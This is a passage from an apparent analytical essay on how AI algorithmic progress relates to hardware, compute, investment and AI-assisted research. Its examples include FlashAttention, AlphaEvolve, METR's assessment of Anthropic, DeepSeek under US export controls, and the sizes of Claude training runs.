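| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention performs 13 per cent more operations than standard attention but runs 5.7 times as fast. Measured by operations, its compute-equivalent gain is 0.89, which would count as a loss. Many earlier methods approximated attention with far fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues point out that they often saved no time and were not widely adopted.

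The size of the gain depends on the on-chip memory. For a passage of N tokens, standard attention moves an amount of data that grows as N² when the passage is long, while FlashAttention moves an amount that grows as

$$\frac{N^2 d^2}{M},$$

where M is how many numbers fit in the on-chip memory of one of the GPU's processors and d is how many numbers represent a token in each part of the attention calculation. The saving is therefore about M/d², ignoring constant factors. With d = 64 and about 50,000 numbers in on-chip memory, that is 12-fold, close to the ninefold reduction in the table. If only 4,096 numbers fitted, the saving would disappear.

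New chips also require new versions of attention code. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 multiplies matrices twice as fast per processor as the previous generation, Hopper, but it is no faster at calculating exponentials, which attention also needs. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates some of the exponentials with polynomials, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be less busy. Its code was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. Code written for Hopper's matrix instructions does not run on Blackwell. Even within the Blackwell generation, according to *MpFA* (2026), attention code written for consumer cards can't make full use of the data-centre chips.

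Low-precision arithmetic depends on hardware in the same way. A chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, but only if it has circuits for them. *Not All Attention Is Equal (2026)* notes that the 8-bit version of FlashAttention-3 brings no speed-up on chips of the A100's generation or earlier. Shorter numbers can also harm training. In the 2005 experiments by Steinkraus and colleagues, a graphics card with 24-bit arithmetic trained up to seven times as fast as simple CPU code, but its network made about twice as many errors.

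Successful code can then influence which ideas researchers pursue next. *GatedFWA (2025)* describes FlashAttention as the default in language-model software and warns that new attention methods that can't use it risk being less relevant in practice. A new method has to compete with an older one that engineers have spent years fitting to the chips.

### Would researchers have found other methods on a fixed budget?

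The amount of compute, like the type of chip, may steer research. Economists call it directed technical change when research moves towards methods that use whichever input is plentiful or cheap. If AI companies expect much larger training runs next year, they have more reason to look for methods that work only in large runs than for methods that help only small models.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this idea to the finding that the main improvements since the LSTM help more at larger scale. They begin with their extreme model, $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, in which training compute T limits how much capability C can gain from better algorithms A.

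Suppose, with invented numbers, that A triples and T grows fivefold every year, but T stops growing after year 2. The next table compares this model with the usual one, in which C = A × T.

| Year | A | T | C in the usual model | C in the extreme model | C ÷ T in the extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 225 | 225 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 25 | 675 | 625 | 25 |
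| 4 | 81 | 25 | 2,025 | 625 | 25 |
| 5 | 243 | 25 | 6,075 | 625 | 25 |

The two models give the same results until compute stops growing, so data from the years of growth could not distinguish them. Once growth stops, capability in the extreme model rises for one more year and then stays at 625. Measured algorithmic progress, C divided by T, also ends in year 3, even though researchers keep tripling A.

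But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers would probably not carry on like this. They suggest that we don't live in a world where people know exactly which designs would produce superintelligence but lack the compute to run them, because researchers with little compute have no incentive to look for such designs and couldn't check that they worked. The methods of the past decade may favour large scale because researchers developed them while compute was growing. If compute stayed limited, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

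To include this response in the example, suppose researchers could also work on methods that help at every scale, and a year of such work doubles capability. While compute is growing, they prefer to triple A. Once A exceeds T, they switch to these methods, and capability reaches 1,250 in year 4 and 2,500 in year 5. The compute freeze then slows algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year instead of ending it.

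How well this would work in practice is unknown. Efficiency has risen more slowly in small training runs than at the frontier. The small-scale rate may understate what is possible, because it comes from years when the best-funded researchers were aiming at large models. But there may also be fewer good methods to find for small runs. Export controls have put some companies in a partly similar position, but a clean test would need capable teams to work for years on a fixed budget.

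### Algorithms that help to make chips

Algorithms also improve hardware. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, too many for engineers to place and connect without software. Printing the circuits also takes heavy computation. The features are so small that light blurs them, so software calculates the mask shape that will produce the intended pattern. In 2023 Nvidia announced that its cuLitho software did this about 40 times as fast on GPUs as existing methods did on CPUs, so today's GPUs can speed up one step in making later ones.

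AI systems have begun to help with chip design, though their contribution is disputed. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to arrange the large blocks of a circuit. In 2021 its developers reported in *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google has used it for several generations of TPUs. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software usually did better. AlphaChip's developers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, and had used much less compute. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand with an addendum. Google's use of the system suggests it is useful in practice, but not that it beats the best alternative given the same time and compute.

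AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, has produced better-measured gains. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important piece of matrix-multiplication code 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. A scheduling rule it devised recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a planned TPU.

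The size of such gains can be judged by how long hardware price-performance takes to improve by the same factor at its recent growth rate of 49 per cent a year. The table includes human-written code for comparison.

| Improvement | Gain | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, training GPT-2 | 3-fold | 2.8 years |
| FlashAttention-4, attention only | up to 1.3-fold | 8 months |
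| AlphaEvolve, training Gemini | 1% less time | 9 days |
| AlphaEvolve, scheduling | 0.7% of capacity | 6 days |

AlphaEvolve's gains are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they are small compared with the general improvement in hardware. The gain from improving any one piece of code is also limited. If a 23 per cent speed-up of one piece saves only 1 per cent of the total time, that piece took up about 5 per cent of the total, so even making it instantaneous would save only that 5 per cent. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues point out that code running at 50 per cent of a chip's maximum speed can at most become twice as fast. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71 per cent, so it can become at most 1.4 times as fast. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) have since gained another 7.3 per cent on average, in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent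 Scheduling*. These figures are for code on existing chips, and a redesigned chip would raise the maximum speed.

### Chips redesigned for neural networks

Algorithms have affected hardware far more by changing what chips are designed to do. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a thousandfold increase over about ten years in the peak speed at which a single Nvidia GPU could run neural networks.

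| Source | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16-fold | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once, such as multiplying small matrices | 12.5-fold | 37% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5-fold | 13% |
| Skipping zeros in the network | 2-fold | 10% |

Manufacturing improvements, which would have helped almost any program, account for only 13 per cent. Most of the rest comes from tailoring the chip to neural networks. Peak speeds exaggerate the benefit, since few networks can use every feature, and the thousandfold figure treats operations on short and long numbers as equal. Still, much of what counts as hardware progress depends on discoveries about algorithms. Shorter numbers, for example, are useful only because researchers found ways to train and run networks with them.

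Chip designers mostly follow methods that have already succeeded. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it makes commercial sense only if it will be used for more than three years. A chip built for matrix multiplication is therefore a safer investment than one with a new and unproven design. The resulting chips make matrix-heavy methods cheaper to run, which gives researchers another reason to prefer them. Hardware changes can also target a single operation. After the B200 left exponentials as a bottleneck in attention, Nvidia's B300 doubled the speed of calculating them, which reduces the need for the polynomial approximation in FlashAttention-4.

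### Dividing one gain between chip and code

The share of progress credited to algorithms can depend on whether the hardware or the software changes first. Figures from Zadouri and colleagues provide an example. For one block of attention, the matrix multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles on a Hopper processor and 1,024 on a Blackwell one, while the exponentials take 1,024 cycles on both. Ignoring memory traffic, simple code that does the two jobs one after the other would take 3,072 cycles on Hopper and 2,048 on Blackwell. Ideal code that does them at the same time would take only as long as the slower job, which is 2,048 cycles on Hopper and 1,024 on Blackwell.

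| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Simple code | 3,072 cycles | 2,048 cycles |
| Ideal code | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |

Going from simple code on Hopper to ideal code on Blackwell gives a threefold gain. If the chip changes first, the chip contributes a factor of 1.5 and the code a factor of 2, so algorithms account for 63 per cent of the logarithmic gain. If the code changes first, the code contributes a factor of 1.5 and the chip a factor of 2, so algorithms account for only 37 per cent.

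Agreeing on an order would determine each share but wouldn't show what caused the gains. Nvidia made matrix multiplication faster because Transformers and other neural networks depend on it, so part of the chip's share is due to earlier algorithms. Programmers wrote the overlapping code because the chip had separate units that could work at the same time, so part of the code's share is due to the hardware. A share of 37 per cent therefore doesn't mean that progress would have been 37 per cent smaller without better algorithms. The effect of a specific change is easier to work out. For example, if Blackwell had kept Hopper's slower matrix units, the ideal code would have needed 2,048 cycles instead of 1,024.

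## Research effort, money and demand as common causes

Chips and algorithms could also have improved together because demand for computing increased funding for both. When people want more computing, chipmakers earn more and can employ more engineers, and software companies can hire more programmers. Universities train more of both, and investors put money into both industries. Demand for computing is the strongest candidate for a common cause because it increases funding for chip and algorithm research in particular, while general economic growth also increases funding for research in unrelated industries.

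### How effort turns into progress

The formula that links research effort to algorithmic efficiency at AI laboratories is a version of one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and it also applies to other technologies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here A can be the level of any technology, such as operations per dollar, and I is the research effort put into it. The left-hand side is the technology's proportional growth rate. β replaces 1 − φ, so a larger β means progress gets harder more quickly.

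If the technology improves at a steady rate, the left-hand side is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. That requires $A^{\beta}$ to grow exactly as fast as $I^{\lambda}$. With $g_A$ and $g_I$ for the growth rates of the technology and of effort,

$$\beta g_A = \lambda g_I, \quad \text{so} \quad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_I = r\,g_I.$$

The ratio r is the return to research. If r is 1, efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. If r is 2, it quadruples.

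The same equation holds for chips and for algorithms, each with its own return and its own growth in effort. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{g_{\text{algorithms}}}{g_{\text{chips}}} = \frac{r_{\text{algorithms}}}{r_{\text{chips}}} \times \frac{\text{growth of effort on algorithms}}{\text{growth of effort on chips}}.$$

Shared demand can make effort grow at the same rate in both fields, but it does not make the returns to that effort equal. Suppose effort grows by 10 per cent a year in both, with a return of 4 for chips and 1 for algorithms. Chips then improve by 46 per cent a year and algorithms by 10 per cent. After 20 years, chips are about 2,000 times better and algorithms about 6.7 times better.

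Changes in demand also take time to affect progress. When research effort starts to grow faster, the rate of progress rises gradually to a new level. If λ is 1 and the rise is small, the rate gets halfway to that level in about the time effort takes to double. A larger rise takes longer to get halfway. That could mean a decade or more in a field where effort doubles every ten years, but less than a year at an AI company that triples its research effort annually. A common cause can therefore speed up two fields at quite different times.

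### Are the returns similar?

The best-known evidence on effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. One example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Its dependence on growing research effort fits the idea that a growing market kept the trend going.

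For software, Erdil and his co-authors estimate a return of 0.825 in computer chess and give 90 per cent intervals for four other fields. The last column of the table shows the returns as the efficiency gain that goes with each doubling of effort.

| Field | Return to research | Gain when effort doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | 1.8-fold |
| Computer vision | 0.821 to 2.420 | 1.8- to 5.4-fold |
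| Reinforcement learning | 0.459 to 3.673 | 1.4- to 13-fold |
| SAT solvers | 1.279 to 6.897 | 2.4- to 119-fold |
| Linear programming | 0.245 to 3.095 | 1.2- to 8.5-fold |

The return for hardware must be well above the estimate for chess. Hanson's figure of a millionfold fall in the cost of computing over four decades equals 20 doublings of computing per dollar. At the chess return of 0.825, research effort would have had to double 24 times, which is growth of about 20 million-fold, or from 100 researchers to two billion. If effort grew a hundredfold instead, the return was about 3, and if it grew twentyfold, about 4.6. These estimates are too high in one respect, because chips also became cheaper as factories made more of them, regardless of research.

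A return of 3 is above the whole interval for computer vision, near the top of the interval for linear programming, and well inside the one for SAT solvers. So equal growth in effort might have produced similar progress in chips and SAT solvers, but probably not in chips and chess programs. For chess software to become twice as efficient every two years, effort would have to double about every 20 months. Effort might grow that fast for a while in a young field that starts with a few enthusiasts. Demand can explain why chips and algorithms both improved for decades, but it explains why their rates were similar only if the returns happened to be close, or if faster growth in effort made up for lower returns.

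Estimates of the returns to research effort are uncertain because nobody knows exactly what to count as effort. For chess, an analyst could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, which makes the return look lower. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because the relevant research ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Measuring effort by spending is no easier, because a surge in demand may raise researchers' salaries as well as their numbers.

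Leaving computing power out of the measure of research effort matters especially here, because it attributes hardware's contribution to the researchers' productivity. Suppose the number of researchers doubles while their research compute grows eightfold, that the two count equally, and that the true return is 1. Research effort then grows fourfold (the square root of 2 × 8), and so does efficiency. An analyst who counts only people will see effort double and efficiency quadruple, and will report a return of 2.

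Erdil and colleagues also found that, in many cases, no measure of research effort fitted the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This is more likely because the records are too short and too smooth for an effect to be visible than because research is useless.

### Staff and computing power at AI companies

Effort at AI companies has grown much faster than in most industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer estimate, which covers the computing power of chips sold each quarter, is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

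In their own calculation, they assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so research effort triples too. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency triples, which gives a return to AI research of 1. The return would be 2.1 with Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold yearly growth in efficiency, and 0.63 with twofold growth, the bottom of his interval. The uncertainty about AI's return therefore spans much of the range between the returns for chess and hardware.

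Because the numbers of people and computers grew at the same rate, the calculation doesn't require knowing which matters more, but it also can't be used to tell which of them matters. The table shows long-run growth in efficiency under three weightings of the two inputs, assuming a return of 1 and that research effort is a weighted product of the two.

| Weight on staff / compute | Both triple each year | Compute stops growing | Staff stops growing |
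|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 3-fold | 3-fold | no growth |
| 50% / 50% | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0% / 100% | 3-fold | no growth | 3-fold |

All the data come from a situation close to the one in the first column of results, where every row is the same. A regression can separate the inputs only through small differences in their growth rates, and the errors in the data may well be larger than those differences. Estimates of how easily staff can replace compute have the same problem.

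### Cheaper chips or larger budgets

The growth of compute itself is easier to divide. The compute a company can buy is its spending multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys, so on a logarithmic scale the two contributions add up:

$$\text{share due to cheaper chips} = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of price-performance})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of training compute})}$$

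Peter Barnett estimated that the price-performance of chips grows 1.3-fold a year. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year at the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues give. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips therefore account for 17 per cent of the growth in training compute (0.262 ÷ 1.504). Epoch AI's more recent rates, 1.49-fold for price-performance and fivefold for training compute, raise the share to 25 per cent.

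| Rates | Price-performance | Training compute | Share due to cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimates | 1.3-fold | 4.5-fold | 17% |
| Recent estimates | 1.49-fold | 5-fold | 25% |
| Slow price-performance, fast compute | 1.36-fold | 6-fold | 17% |
| Fast price-performance, slow compute | 1.66-fold | 4-fold | 37% |

The second-to-last row uses the ends of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals that favour spending, and the last row uses the ends that favour chips. Even in the last row, spending accounts for almost two-thirds.

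Ho and Whitfill put the growth of research compute at 3.7-fold a year. At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, cheaper chips account for about 30 per cent of that growth. They account for a smaller share of the growth in research effort as a whole, because that also includes researchers, whose salaries have to be funded separately. Investment is therefore a better candidate than falling hardware costs for the main driver of recent algorithmic progress in AI.

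Cunningham and colleagues describe the companies' budgets as financed largely by investors' expectations of future profits rather than by current revenue. Revenue is catching up, though. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total.

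If money drives algorithmic progress, that progress should follow budgets rather than chip prices. Spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever, and Cunningham and colleagues list this among the reasons that AI progress might slow. If budgets stopped growing while chips kept improving, training compute would grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithmic progress then slowed sharply, that would be good evidence that investment had been driving it, though it wouldn't show whether the cause was slower growth in staff or in compute.

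### A cause of both, or a step between them

The split between spending and price understates hardware's influence if cheaper hardware attracts the spending. For example, a fall in chip prices might make a new product affordable, the product might attract investors, and its maker might use their money to hire people who find better algorithms. Money would then be a step through which hardware affects algorithms, rather than a common cause of both.

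If companies buy 2 per cent more compute for every 1 per cent fall in its price, a 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance would raise compute 2.2-fold a year, because companies would spend more and each dollar would buy more. Cheaper chips would then account for half of the growth in training compute instead of a quarter. They would account for all of it if companies bought about 4 per cent more for each 1 per cent fall in price.

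Purchases of AI chips surged in 2023, well before price-performance jumped, which is evidence against such a strong response to falling chip prices. Buyers seem to have reacted to what AI models could do instead. Past price falls may still have been necessary, since nobody could have afforded those models on the chips of 2010.

The early history of graphics processors fits the intermediate step much better, because large investments in AI came only after these cheap gaming chips had helped show that deep networks worked.

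Correlations can't show whether money is a common cause of hardware and algorithmic gains or a step by which hardware gains cause algorithmic ones. In both cases, hardware and algorithms will rise together, and the link between them will vanish if an analyst compares only periods with equal funding. If money is an intermediate step, this comparison removes the effect the analyst is looking for. A better test is an unexpected rise in chip prices, with companies free to change their budgets. If cheap chips had been attracting the money, investment should fall and research on algorithms should slow, even in areas that need little compute. If money had been driving both fields independently, investment should continue, and only research that needs a lot of compute should slow.

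### Digital methods and software tools

Hanson's remaining candidates also fit this formula. His "digital" explanation, that formal reasoning helps with both chips and algorithms, concerns the returns to research effort rather than the amount of effort. It could therefore explain why returns are similar in the two fields, which the demand account does not. But chips also depend on materials and factories, which formal reasoning improves much less.

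Better software tools would raise effective research effort in both hardware and algorithms. Hanson gave this explanation little weight, which was reasonable in 2013, but it is much more plausible now that AI systems write code and run experiments.

### AI as a research input

The most detailed outside study of how much these systems speed up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then (95 per cent interval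 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence for the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure is 1.4 times when the data include models from other companies.

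Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If training compute keeps its old growth rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration:

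$$\text{required speed-up of algorithmic progress} = 2 + \frac{\text{growth rate of training compute}}{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}$$

With fivefold and sixfold yearly growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, the answer is 2.9, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She lowers her range to 2 to 3 to allow for causes other than AI. If researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up four- to ninefold. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, which makes new ones harder to find, so she roughly estimates tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

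Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy them more research compute. Tadepalli's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute an exponent of 0.45, so if both grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55 per cent of the logarithmic gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent attributes about 44 per cent to AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

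Both figures could be right, because they measure different effects. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI's total effect includes what that compute contributed. The lower figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if a regulator limited research compute, since researchers would then have AI's help but not the extra experiments.

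Random assignment avoids some of this confounding. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The companies' funding and hiring can't explain that difference. But the trial covers only one well-defined task, and no group worked without AI.

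If AI help became strong enough, algorithms could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from models that scored 16 points above those of early 2025. That works out at 9 per cent a point, and the fourfold figure was probably too high. In a separate test they describe, AI agents working on faster training for a small language model found cheap improvements at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on human labour kept producing gains. These estimates predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the effect of each point has probably been rising.

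AI will be a common cause of hardware and algorithmic gains only if it speeds up chip research as well as algorithm research. So far it has made only small contributions to chip research. A new chip also takes two to three years to develop, while a programmer can test many changes to training code within a day. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. For the next few years, AI is therefore likely to speed up algorithms more than hardware and make their rates of progress less alike.

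## Cases in which compute and algorithmic progress came apart

Spending, staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown together at AI companies, so the most informative cases are those in which only one of them changed. For example, if research compute grows more slowly but efficiency keeps rising at its old rate, efficiency can't depend heavily on research compute.

To test whether compute drives algorithmic progress, a change in compute should have a cause unrelated to that progress. If a company cuts its compute budget because its research has stopped producing results, growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency will slow together even if neither affects the other. The kind of compute also matters, because a laboratory can keep its training runs small while greatly expanding its experiments.

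Three cases come close to such a test: US controls on chip exports to China, leading laboratories that kept most of their training runs fairly small, and a public contest in which everyone uses the same machine.

### DeepSeek and the export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US government barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did the arithmetic used in AI about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. A year later, the government barred sales of the H800 to China too.

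The Chinese company DeepSeek became the best-known example for people who argue that scarcity leads to efficiency. Its V3 model of December 2024 came close to the best American models of the time after about two months of training on 2,048 H800 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

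Some of V3's methods were well suited to working under the restrictions. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are spread over many machines, so its chips constantly exchange data, which H800s do slowly. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processors for communication and arranged the work so that calculation could continue while data moved. This looks like directed technical change, with researchers economising on what was scarce. Other methods would have been useful even without the restrictions. DeepSeek's previous model, V2, cost 42.5 per cent less to train than the model before it and needed 93 per cent less memory for the attention data it stores while generating text.

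V3 is a poor test of what happens when compute is scarce, because the H800 was slow at communication but not at arithmetic. DeepSeek also had many more chips than the final run used. Its parent company, a hedge fund, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the export controls, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. V3's final run would have used about 4 per cent of those. The $5.6 million figure also excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated.

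Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was no more efficient than the existing trend would predict. He estimated that training costs normally fall about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. On those figures, it would be ordinary progress for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But he was right to compare V3 with the trend and not with the cost of older models, because if scarcity had led to unusual efficiency, V3 should have been clearly ahead of the trend.

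DeepSeek could also learn from companies with more chips. Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts language models years earlier. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, showed that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek reported that R1's additional training had cost only $294,000. Finding a working method costs much less when someone else has shown that one exists. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained such output.

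The gap between American and Chinese models allows a rough comparison of how efficient the two countries' training methods are. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, their product grows 30-fold a year, so a seven-month lag corresponds to about a sevenfold difference in that product. In 2025 Epoch AI found that American AI clusters had about five times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If Chinese training runs were also five times smaller, Chinese methods would be about 1.5 times less efficient than American ones. If the runs were ten times smaller, Chinese methods would be about 1.4 times more efficient.

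So the two countries' methods are probably about equally efficient, as one would expect if methods spread within months, whoever invents them. Scarcity may have had some effect, but probably not enough to give China a large and lasting lead in efficiency. If methods do spread that quickly, we also can't tell from these laboratories how fast algorithms would improve if everyone were short of chips.

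DeepSeek's statements suggest that it would rather have had more compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute than the leading companies.

A comparison of Chinese AI research before and after the export controls of October 2022 would mix their effects with those of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than eight weeks later. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have studied US export controls econometrically, but they measured the losses of American suppliers, not the progress of Chinese algorithms. A better comparison would use the details of the restrictions. If the H800's slow connections redirected research, Chinese laboratories should have published more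 methods that reduce communication between chips than laboratories elsewhere did, without a similar increase in methods that reduce arithmetic.

### Frontier models with fairly small training runs

Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than the usual trend would predict. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in early 2023. At the usual fivefold growth a year, training runs would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 operations by early 2026, or 25 times that limit. Kaplan attributes the difference to algorithms, which he thinks have dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even with no limit on the pace of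 its internal research.

The figure is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic's training runs grew. If an earlier Claude model took 5 × 10^24 operations and a recent one took 9 × 10^25, compute grew 18-fold while staying below 10^26. The figure also covers only "most" models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning, but Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Those models matter most for judging whether the frontier advanced without larger runs.

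Kaplan also published a more detailed record of how Anthropic's models had improved. The next table compares pretraining loss (a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins) with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
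| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. Within each company, capability rose by 10 to 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

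These gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which is a better method but also uses compute. Pretraining loss stayed the same between o1 and o3, but OpenAI said it had increased the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold. An analyst who tracked only pretraining would attribute the entire 6.5-point difference between the two models to algorithms, although some of it came from the extra compute.

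In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Larger training runs, better methods and better data could each have caused these falls. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its models could also have improved on that test just by training on more code.

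Research compute has grown. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

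A rough calculation shows how large the gap between the two kinds of compute has become. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Over half of $8.9 billion would pay for more than 30 such runs in six months. Anthropic pays different prices and uses several kinds of chip, but no plausible correction for this would make training runs look like the main use of its compute.

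Kaplan can hold both that algorithms have dominated and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's record is good evidence that algorithms can improve quickly without equally fast growth in the size of a training run. But its research compute grew quickly throughout, so we can't tell from its record what would happen if that growth stopped.

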